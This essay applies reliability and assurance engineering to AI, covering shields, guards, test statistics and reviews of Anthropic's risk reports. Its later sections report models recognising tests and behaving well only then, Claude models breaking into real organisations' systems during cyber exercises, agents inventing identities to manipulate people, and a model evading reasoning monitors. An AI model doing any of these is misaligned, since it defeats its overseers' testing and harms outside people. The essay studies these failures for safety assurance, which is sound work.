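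Some tasks have no automatic backup. Adelard expects that an AI component will usually have to hand over to a person, because conventional software can't do the component's job. That person has to notice the problem, understand it and act in time, after long periods in which nothing went wrong.

### Shields in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers call their version of the guard a *shield*, and it restricts an agent's actions during training as well as in use. A classic shield uses a model of the environment to block any action that could break a safety rule. It offers strong protection if the model is right, but for many tasks nobody has an accurate one.

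Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, replace the model with a second neural network, the cost critic, which learns to estimate the lowest future cost that can follow each action. The agent also carries a risk budget, the expected cost that it may still incur. The shield lets the agent's plan through if its estimated cost fits the budget. If not, the shield mixes in the safest known action just often enough to bring the expected cost down to the budget. Leaving discounting aside, the safest action gets a probability of

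λ = (t − x)/(t − q)

where t is the estimated cost of the plan, q that of the safest action and x the budget. With a plan that costs 0.8, a safest action that costs 0.2 and a budget of 0.5, λ is one half.

The result is safe only on average. In one example from Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the cost limit is 0.5 and the best permitted policy takes a risky action half the time. A classic shield would block that action, which they consider a drawback because it gives up reward that the limit allows. But if the risky action were driving at somebody, a warehouse owner would want it blocked.

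The paper proves a bound on expected cost that holds throughout training and depends only on the critic's accuracy, and it reports fewer violations than other methods, even early on. But the critic is also learned, so an engineer who doubts the policy would want to know how to establish the critic's accuracy in a new building. This shield therefore belongs nearer the trustworthiness end of the spectrum than its name suggests.

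### When the guard has to see

A guard without machine learning works well if simple sensors can detect the danger. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. Ordinary navigation and guidance systems can locate the drone and turn it back. A robot in a cage can be guarded the same way.

A self-driving car is harder to guard because the danger depends on what the things around it are and where they are going. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, the car used its laser sensors to reclassify her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" or unknown, and each time it failed to establish where she was heading.

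A perfectly programmed guard that checked that car's planned movements against the car's own picture of the road could have approved them right up to the crash, because the mistake was in the picture. Some proposed safety layers for self-driving cars have this weakness because they check actions against the same picture that the main system uses.

Automatic emergency braking avoids the problem by asking a simpler question, whether something solid is ahead. But a US study of 5.9 million crashes by human drivers needed 37 categories to sort them, and many aren't forward collisions. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current braking systems did something to prevent rear-end crashes and nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. Bloomfield and Rushby compare several ways of combining learned perception with guards:

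| Arrangement | What the guard relies on | Can engineers assure the whole system? |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | — | No |
| Guard that checks actions | The main system's learned perception | No |
| Guard that checks actions | A picture combined from several different learned systems | Weakly |
| Conventional backup | Its own simple sensors | Yes, if it covers the hazards and its interventions are acceptable |
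| Conventional backup plus a guard that checks actions | Both simple sensors and learned perception | Yes, and the backup has to act less often |

They also suggest giving a car several simple backups, each for a narrow set of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. A detector would choose the right backup for the conditions. It might need machine learning too, but its task is much easier than recognising everything on a road.

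### When redundant parts fail together

Combining several learned systems helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. The separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment often failed on the same inputs, and learned systems that share training data have more in common than those programs did.

*The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), an earlier report for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), works through the optimistic case, in which sensors fail independently. If five such sensors are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right 99.1 percent of the time. Now suppose that 2 percent of objects are of a kind missing from all the training data, and that all five sensors miss them. Each sensor can still be right 90 percent of the time overall, but the majority now fails on about 2.5 percent of objects instead of 0.9 percent. Adding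 more sensors of the same kind could not bring the failure rate below 2 percent.

The same report found signs of this in a benchmark for tracking objects in video. One of the better systems missed about 24 percent of objects in an average frame, and it lost track of 22 percent of the objects for most of the time they were in view. If it had missed different objects in each frame, it would have detected nearly all of them eventually. But the objects that were hard to see in one frame were also hard to see in the next, so the repeated looks added little.

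Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend diversity. Systems with different components are generally more reliable than single ones, but it is very hard to say by how much in a particular case. Engineers can look for signs that failures are linked and can justify modest confidence that they aren't. That confidence is enough for a layer that only reduces how often the emergency brake is needed, but it doesn't justify multiplying two small probabilities and putting the result in an assurance case.

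### What regulators accept

Developers of safety-critical applications currently have a clearer path to approval if they guard the learned part, because regulators already know how to assess a conventional brake or shutdown system. For example, the industry guideline F3269-17 endorses conventional monitors around complex functions in unmanned aircraft. The rules for certifying the learned part itself are mostly still in draft.

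Adelard advised Britain's nuclear regulator in a 2026 report that an AI component can't currently achieve the same reliability as conventional software. A nuclear site could still justify using one on any of three grounds: the rest of the system can tolerate whatever the component does, other parts or people prevent the resulting hazards, or the component removes more risk than it adds. The last ground follows from the British rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable. For example, a robot that sometimes fails might still be justified if it keeps people out of a radioactive building.

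Adelard thinks a component that keeps learning in service would be acceptable only where the system could tolerate anything the component might do. It expects full autonomy to be limited to jobs that don't affect safety, or to settings, such as an enclosed space, where physical limits make every possible action safe. Adelard's report is advice, not regulation, but few safety arguments that rely on the learned part alone would be acceptable under it.

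European aviation regulators are trying to make more room for machine learning. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) write in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the aviation industry wants it for tasks that conventional engineering can't readily solve, such as seeing in poor visibility. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal for detailed specifications on "AI trustworthiness" on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA intends the specifications to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act while keeping aviation as safe as it is now.

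The proposal is a general framework. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. The work builds on EASA guidance for "level 1 and 2" machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not systems that act alone. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still called the specifications a proposed amendment and the next issue of its guidance "proposed".

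Aircraft makers are also waiting for a common engineering standard with guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft systems that contain machine learning. SAE International calls it ARP6983, and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls it ED-324. The joint committee began work in 2019 and has published a statement of concerns about gaps in the current approach to certification. EUROCAE released a draft for comment in *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). In August 2025, slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) listed June 2026 as the publication target, while the working group's EUROCAE page lists 31 December 2026.

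The car industry is further along in publishing standards. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to road vehicles that use AI. According to Adelard's summary, it covers undesired behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors or random hardware failures, and describes properties that a carmaker can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, covers both routes, with guidance on using AI within a safety function and on using conventional safety functions to control AI-controlled equipment.

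Carmakers need the trustworthiness route more than nuclear operators do, because tight restrictions would stop a robotaxi from doing its job. These documents help carmakers organise an assurance case, but carmakers still have to find evidence that the car's perception is accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can yet provide that evidence with the confidence required for aircraft.

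## Reliability engineering's assumptions and advanced AI

A robotaxi at least has only one job. A general-purpose AI agent does whatever its users ask of it. An engineer who wants to state a failure rate for such an agent has to make four assumptions that are usually safe for a pump or a flight computer:

1. Real use resembles the use that the engineers tested.
2. The system does not react to being tested.
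3. Engineers can work out the hazards from the system's intended function.
4. That function limits how bad a failure can be.

The delivery vehicle roughly meets all four assumptions. It works in one warehouse, its 48 sensor readings contain no sign that a trip is a test, its job is to carry goods, and the worst it can do is hit something at low speed.

### Testing without a known use

Passing 3,000 tests without a failure supports even a modest claim, such as one failure in 1,000 tasks, only if the testers drew those tests at random from the operational profile. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that trying the system haphazardly is not random sampling. Nobody knows all the future applications of a general-purpose model, so testers can't tell whether their tests cover them.

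The profile also keeps changing. People give an agent harder work as it improves, so a new model faces different tasks from its predecessor. An agent that works for many hours also creates many of its own situations, since what it meets in the twentieth hour depends on what it did in the first nineteen. In the formula p = Σ P(x) f(x), the warehouse determined P and training determined f, but training a long-running agent changes both.

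Experience in service helps less if the remaining faults are numerous and individually rare. Bloomfield and Rushby take an example from Koopman, which compares two systems with the same overall failure rate:

| | A few common faults | Many rare faults |
|---|---|---|
| Serious faults | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each one causes a failure | Once in 100 million demands | Once in 100 billion demands |
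| Overall failure rate | One in a million | One in a million |
| Faults that appear in a billion demands | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Failure rate after repairing those faults | About one in 20 billion | Still about one in a million |

The last row assumes that every repair works. Bloomfield and Rushby expect language models to resemble the right-hand column, with minor failures becoming less frequent as the models improve but serious ones hardly declining.

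### When a model recognises the test

The 3/n rule needs a correction if a model can tell that somebody is testing it, an ability that researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Suppose a model recognises a test with probability q and then always behaves well. When it doesn't recognise the test, it fails with the same probability p as in real use. The chance of a failure on any one test is then p(1 − q), so the chance of n clean tests is

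(1 − p(1 − q))ⁿ

Setting this equal to 0.05 and using the same approximation as before gives

p ≈ 3/(n(1 − q))

The tests that the model recognises contribute nothing, which leaves n(1 − q) useful ones. For 3,000 clean tests, the results are:

| Chance of recognising a test (q) | Useful tests | Failure probability could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 0.002 |
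| 0.9 | 300 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 30 | 0.1 |
| 0.999 | 3 | About 1 |

At q = 0.99, a test record that seems to support a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 supports only a limit of one in ten. The developer would need 300,000 tests without a failure to support the one-in-1,000 limit.

The formula's limit on the failure rate is too low if dangerous tests are easier to recognise than ordinary ones, which seems likely because researchers have to contrive them. Suppose 1 percent of tasks offer a chance to do serious harm. The model takes every such chance in real use, but recognises every test of this kind and behaves well. If it never recognises an ordinary test, q is 0.01, and the formula gives a limit of about 0.001 after 3,000 clean tests, although the real failure rate is 0.01, ten times higher.

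### How often models recognise tests

Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often detected when it was being tested. More recently, the trade news site Forkast reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Forkast also reported that, in earlier tests, 16 percent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that the model might be in an alignment test, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5.

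OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but performed similarly on most alignment tests. If q rose while the scores stayed the same, the scores now support a weaker claim. Mowshowitz concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, people should assume that future Astra models will always recognise tests. That conclusion extrapolates a trend, and clean tests would be worthless if it came true.

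If accurate, a q of 0.411 hardly matters, because it raises the limit only from 0.001 to 0.0017. But researchers mostly detect awareness by reading a model's written reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A fall from 43 to 16 percent could therefore mean that the newer model recognised fewer tests or that it mentioned fewer of them. The opposite error is also possible, because a model can write that it is probably in a test and then do what it would have done anyway, in which case the test is still useful.

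These doubts affect how to read good results. After the hacking incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will exceed its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This may well be a real improvement, but the zero could also be partly due to the model recognising that it was being tested. On 9 September, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and advised reading the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

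### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Engineers have already dealt with a machine that behaved differently when it was being tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had put software in its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests. The software used the movement of the steering wheel, among other signals, because the wheel hardly moves while a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. It turned the emissions controls fully on only during tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

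For the official test, q was close to 1, so repeating it thousands of times would have taught regulators almost nothing. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by attaching portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. An AI developer can similarly study records of real use, but by then a serious failure will already have caused harm.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the switch deliberately, so investigators could look for it in the code. If a model learns to behave differently in tests, no one has programmed that behavior, and there may be no single part of the network where investigators could look for it.

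### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model's task was to retrieve secret information in a fictional scenario. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave the model access to the real internet.

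This time the confusion was reversed, and models treated real systems as part of a test. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic at first attributed the incidents to such mistaken beliefs, but it withdrew that explanation after its researchers re-ran the model from points in the record with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, assuming that the exercise included that company.

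Anthropic then built a simulated version of the situation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of attempts. Two newer models behaved similarly roughly 30 percent of the time, always after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. If they behave worse when they think nothing is real, the 30 percent may overstate how often they would do this to real systems, unless they also mistake real systems for simulated ones.

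A failure rate means little without an operational profile, as these incidents also show. In its first report, in July, Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs that could have reached the internet. Those incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Neither that figure nor the 80 percent from the simulated version is the failure rate of Mythos 5 in use. The first combines runs from several models, most of them uneventful, and the second comes from testing one model in a situation designed to provoke the failure.

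### Hazards that the function doesn't suggest

An FMEA starts from a list of functions. In these exercises, the agent's function was to find secret information, so the obvious failure mode is not finding it. Breaking into an unrelated organisation is much harder to derive from that function. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not anticipate the incidents in its pre-release testing. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope.

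An engineer could reply that STPA is a better place to start because it doesn't require a failed component. An analyst using it would ask what happens if the isolation fails and who would notice. One incident from January 2026 went unnoticed until August. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

This is a good reply, and it makes the incidents look more foreseeable than they first seem, but isolation is only part of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. An analyst might have listed "acts outside its permission" as a hazard without foreseeing how the model would discount the evidence it had. Bloomfield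 and Rushby suggest that HAZOP analysts studying an AI system should also ask what happens if an output is a lie.

Khlaaf thinks nobody can evaluate a general model's risks until someone defines its *operational design domain*, the specific conditions in which it is meant to work. A hospital could do this for an agent that books appointments. A developer that sells one model to millions of people would have to turn many of them away or leave most of the analysis to its customers. A written domain also protects people only if someone checks that its conditions hold, such as "no internet access" in the four exercises.

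Some hazards don't involve a failure, so a tester who counts failures would record the harmful behavior as a success. Bloomfield and Rushby note that harm can come from what a system is able to do, as when a model correctly helps a criminal find a weakness in someone's software.

### How bad a failure can be

An aircraft accident can kill the people on board and some on the ground, so before anyone designs an aircraft, regulators can decide how rare such accidents must be. An agent's worst outcome depends much less on its task than on what it can access. The models harmed organisations that had nothing to do with the exercises because the network was open. If it had been closed, the same models attempting the same exercises could at worst have wasted some computing time.

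Engineers can partly restore the limit by restricting access, but an agent that can't send messages, spend money or change files is also much less useful. Wide deployment is another problem because copies of one model share its faults. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when they are replicated widely. For example, a fault that wastes an afternoon at one company could do so at 100,000 companies on the same day.

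### Opponents inside the system

Security engineers have always assumed that attackers respond to their tests and defenses, as a burglar does by studying an alarm, so they don't estimate a failure rate per hour for attackers. Instead, they choose a *design basis threat*, the strongest attack they commit to withstanding, much as designers of a nuclear plant choose the largest credible tsunami. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this approach for AI, along with closer integration of safety and security.

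The approach doesn't need to assume that the component is passive, but it has to be adapted to protect the environment from the system. Khlaaf points out that this is the aim of safety, whereas security protects a system from its environment. An agent that works around its restrictions resembles a dishonest employee more than a burglar, because it already has legitimate access. Organisations defend against dishonest employees with measures such as narrow permissions, a second person's approval for large payments and logs that the employee can't edit.

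Designers still have to decide how capable an opponent to plan for. Unlike a tsunami, an AI model can become more capable with each release, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede that it may be difficult to list enough design basis events for AI. The monitoring results after the 2026 incidents are mixed. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behaviour reliably. But a set of offline monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A guard on a self-driving car has the same weakness if it relies on the car's own picture of the road. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of this kind in some tests.

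### Layers and resilience

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that nobody can assure a general-purpose model without knowing its application. They therefore want application builders to put checks around the model and model developers to provide the connections those checks need. They don't object to protections inside the model, but they doubt that anyone can show these protections are independent of the model's mistakes. General rules are also hard to apply without context. For example, a guard can't easily distinguish a student who is cheating from someone writing in a second language when either asks for an essay to be rewritten.

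They add a further layer, *resilience*, which is the capacity to recover after something has gone wrong. They distinguish resilience to events that designers planned for, which engineers often achieve with redundancy, from resilience to unanticipated events, which is much harder to achieve. For advanced AI, the second kind requires measures well outside the AI system itself. To guard against AI-assisted biological weapons, for instance, they suggest controlling access to the ingredients and developing antidotes, as well as testing models. They also want public agencies and citizen groups to watch for slow harms, such as gradually rising unemployment, that no single failure would reveal.

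Recovery cannot help with an irreversible catastrophe, as Bloomfield and Rushby recognise, but the same methods can detect near misses before one happens. Anthropic took a somewhat similar approach in response to the incidents. It searched roughly 481 million transcripts, found no other case of similar severity, and agreed to an independent investigation by METR. Aviation has worked this way for decades, with the important difference that airlines and manufacturers must report incidents and regulators can ground a fleet.

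Bloomfield and Rushby are much less confident about guarding artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, because a guard has to judge actions in terms that people understand and AGI might represent the world quite differently. In October 2025 they still considered the threat remote because they thought current technology was far from real intelligence. Less than a year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98 percent on the fourth tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had helped to solve long-standing open problems. Their timing now looks doubtful. But they also argue that humanity's power comes more from cooperation than from intelligence, and a mathematics score doesn't test that claim.

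### One in a trillion

In Bloomfield and Rushby's rough scale, weak assurance supports a failure rate of about one in 1,000, modest assurance one in a million, and strong assurance one in a billion, the level for fatal aircraft accidents. For AI that might threaten humanity's existence, they suggest that "exceptional" assurance of one in a trillion might be appropriate. They call these figures speculative and say the right values would depend on how many systems are in use and what harm they could do.

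Whether a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe is acceptable depends on the exposure. It would be far too high if it applied to each hour that each copy of a model runs, and a million copies ran all year. They would accumulate about 8.8 billion hours, so the chance of a catastrophe would be about 0.9 percent a year and 58 percent over a century.

Testing couldn't show that an AI system fails less than once per trillion hours. By the 3/n rule, that would take 3 trillion hours without a failure, which a million copies running continuously would need about 340 years to accumulate. Developers replace their models far sooner.

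Engineers sometimes use *bootstrapping* to avoid gathering all the evidence in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers have good reason to be 95 percent confident that a system contains no faults, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure can support a claim about the next 100,000 hours. That might cover a small fleet's first year, and a year without failures then supports a larger claim for the second. The earliest users bear the most risk, which is acceptable for aircraft partly because people can investigate a crash and ground the rest of the fleet. Bootstrapping offers much less when the first failure could make recovery impossible, or when each retrained model needs a new argument.

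Most of the confidence would therefore have to come from understanding the design, and any doubt about that understanding limits how low a failure rate engineers can claim. Suppose they argue that the rate is one in a trillion and are 95 percent sure that their argument is sound. If the rate is one in a million when the argument is wrong, the overall rate is about 0.05 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 20 million. This is 50,000 times the target, and further work on the argument would help only if it reduced the 5 percent doubt or the failure rate if the argument is wrong.

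Adding safeguards has a similar limit, because their failures can share a cause. Four independent safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a trillion demands. But suppose 1 percent of the first safeguard's failures have a cause that also defeats the other three, such as a model capable enough to bypass all four. All four would then fail together at least once in 100,000 demands.

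Nobody can currently support a figure of one in a trillion for a capable agent with wide access to the world. Bloomfield and Rushby use the figure mainly to show how far present methods fall short. Assurance for the most critical aircraft software typically costs more than developing it, whereas AI companies often assess catastrophic risks with *red teams*, groups of people who try to make a model misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the real defences against existential threats to lie outside the system, including people acting together to destroy it.

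A developer could more plausibly argue that a particular agent lacks the access it would need to cause a catastrophe, because people can inspect networks, permissions and locked laboratories without predicting what the agent will do. But even this argument depends on how the agent behaves if it can talk to someone who can give it more access.

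## What benchmark research leaves out about advanced AI

A benchmark score doesn't commit a developer to any particular decision. If a model gets 90 percent on a test of agents, its developer can release it, hold it back or give it unrestricted access to a data centre without contradicting the score. Engineers first write down what must be true before a system goes into service, then look for evidence that it is true, and check again whenever the system changes or something goes wrong. Dobbe complains that AI safety has learned too little from them, but AI companies have recently begun to adopt these practices for their most capable models. Anthropic has made enough of this work public for outsiders to judge the result.

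### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out in August, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low as of July. Eight smaller claims support that rating. In substance, they are:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would help them evade oversight.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is expected to do little harm.
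3. Severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about, and that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely.
4. Severe unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is expected to do little harm.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are only somewhat likely to prevent one from unknown misalignment that is present everywhere.
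7. Anthropic has considered the threats well enough.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

An engineer would recognise this as an assurance case. Its main advantage is that a critic can point to the weak step.

Claim 3, for example, depends on four kinds of evidence. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of the current ones each make hidden misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately adversarial training and a review of the training Anthropic used each make it "somewhat unlikely". Together they are supposed to make it "very unlikely", but whether they do depends on how far their weaknesses overlap.

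Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assessor starts at even odds, and that each "unlikely" alone would lower the probability to 10 percent and each "somewhat unlikely" to 25 percent. If the four kinds of evidence are independent, together they lower it to about 0.14 percent. But a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would make both its own assessment and the experience with its predecessors unreliable. If all four kinds of evidence shared that weakness completely, together they would lower the probability only to 10 percent, as the strongest of them would alone. Anthropic lists among the limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

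### Why METR agreed

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

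A person can accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it without contradiction. An engineer who doesn't know whether a delivery vehicle steers well can still agree that it won't kill anybody if its top speed is walking pace. If the owner fits a faster motor, the engineer no longer has that reason to agree.

The same thing happens with a model's capabilities. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model is badly misaligned, a one in 1,000 chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 50 percent chance that the safeguards would fail. The risk is then one in 10,000. If the next model is equally likely to be misaligned and meets the same safeguards, but has a one in ten chance of being capable enough, the risk is one in 100. (These numbers are invented too.)

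A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, had agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, partly for the same reason, the models' limited capabilities. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that evaluation awareness might weaken the alignment assessment. The case for low risk therefore still relies on limited capabilities, and capabilities are changing faster than the other factors.

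Anthropic deserves some credit for revising its risk rating in response to evidence. In February it rated the risk "very low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company raised the rating to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents.

### Setting the limit before the result

An acceptance limit is most useful if its author fixes both the limit and the way of measuring it before seeing the result. Anthropic has such a limit for AI that speeds up AI research. According to SiliconANGLE, the company expects that this speedup may start to become a problem at "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". In August, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached this point, though it was less confident than before.

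In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low. It was less sure than Anthropic about the early warning threshold, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it. METR and Anthropic were looking at much of the same evidence. A threshold of "a doubling" leaves a lot to judgement, because nobody can rerun 2026 without AI to see how fast research would have gone.

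Anthropic had also updated the threshold since its previous risk report, along with the one for new biological and chemical weapons. It may have had good reasons, since a first threshold is seldom the best one. But when a threshold changes between two tests, readers can't easily tell whether a system passed because it was safe or because the threshold was different. A developer can avoid this doubt by reporting each result against both the old and new thresholds.

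A limit also needs a consequence for exceeding it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between the policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin objects that the company's latest scaling policy drops its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the changes as necessary for flexibility. Aircraft makers would also have more flexibility if they could fly passengers after failing certification, but certification would then provide less assurance of safety.

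### How often and how badly

When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, it asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

A benchmark of hacking skill would record only whether the model got the data, so it could count one of these runs as a success. A safety benchmark might record a 21 percent failure rate, but with so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 36 percent. The result also applies only to one challenge, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off.

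Neither benchmark would show how severe the nine runs were. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes agents in that evaluation inventing human identities and using them for social engineering (manipulating people to get information or access). A stray request to a stranger's server might also count as an unsanctioned action, and it would raise the failure rate by the same amount. An engineer would grade the runs by severity before calculating any rate and investigate the worst one even if it never happened again.

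Khlaaf gives an example of such a grading for a language model, in which the hazard is text whose bias harms some groups more than others. Its severity is "critical", because it could lead to injuries to several people, and its likelihood is between one in 1,000 and one in ten. Khlaaf doesn't say how to estimate the likelihood, which would need methods that nobody has developed yet. Even without a good estimate, a developer could publish the number of failures at each level of severity. If 10,000 relevant test runs contained no failures at the worst level, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 for the rate of those failures, even if the runs contained a thousand trivial mistakes.

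Repeating each test, as Rabanser and colleagues did with AI agents, gives a better estimate of how often a model fails. Suppose a model has an independent 3 percent chance of getting a question wrong on each try. It would score 97 percent on a single try, but it would get all of five tries right on only 86 percent of questions. Even the lower figure doesn't measure how often the model would fail in use, because the questions may not resemble the job. A wrong answer about a picture of a cat also lowers the score as much as one about a picture of a warning label.

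### Who checks the work

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's October review and to redact any part of it, which would make an auditor uncomfortable. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR made some minor changes after feedback from the company but did not change its conclusions. METR relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's own report and described its review as relatively lightweight.

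In November METR had much better access, but readers learned less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason for a company worried about a race, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself found hard to interpret.

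In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This last objection seems the most serious, because an aviation regulator can refuse a certificate, while METR can only publish its disagreement.

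Still, outside assessors with no formal power have already found problems. In its February report, Anthropic used a small staff survey as evidence that its models could not automate research. METR (2026) noticed that the company had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". METR said it agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Outside assessment also helped indirectly, because Anthropic found the fourth break-in, which its first scan had missed, while collecting material to share with METR.

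Anthropic's report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude may well find mistakes in the assessment, but engineers would not count its review as independent.

Gyges was responding to a September 2026 essay in which Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, and giving them ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei wants every frontier AI company to do the same.

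Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verification and auditing is premature. The industry has no shared technical standards for safety yet. AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too vague to verify or disprove, and it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught a model to do well on alignment benchmarks. Cotra would therefore have outside investigators produce evidence first, much as scientists do, and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and other scientists could judge the investigators' competence. Engineers, by contrast, state a claim before testing it. Cotra's order seems right for hazards that nobody yet knows how to measure, though an engineer would add that someone should still write down the limit before the release decision.

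### After every retraining

AI companies usually examine a model just before its public release. Anthropic's staff were already making heavy use of an unreleased model, which the August report calls Model 2 and rates as more capable than Mythos 5. An examination tied to public release would have come after that use began, or not at all if the model was never released.

In a June progress report, METR (2026) preferred to assess a whole company at regular intervals. It had tried this in a pilot, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which looked at the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Regular assessments suit companies that change their models constantly. But an engineer would also want a new assessment after each important change, because a model retrained the day after a quarterly assessment can be very different from the one assessed.

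Safeguards need the same attention as models. A blog post on the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests. Afterwards, the company judged its past chemical and biological risk less favourably. Engineers test a shutdown system at fixed intervals because it may be broken for months before anyone needs it. A monthly test with known dangerous requests might have exposed the gap much sooner.

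Cotra notes that after the recent incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning training to improve safety. A limit fixed in advance would make such a decision easier to check, because outsiders would know what conditions must be met before training speeds up again.
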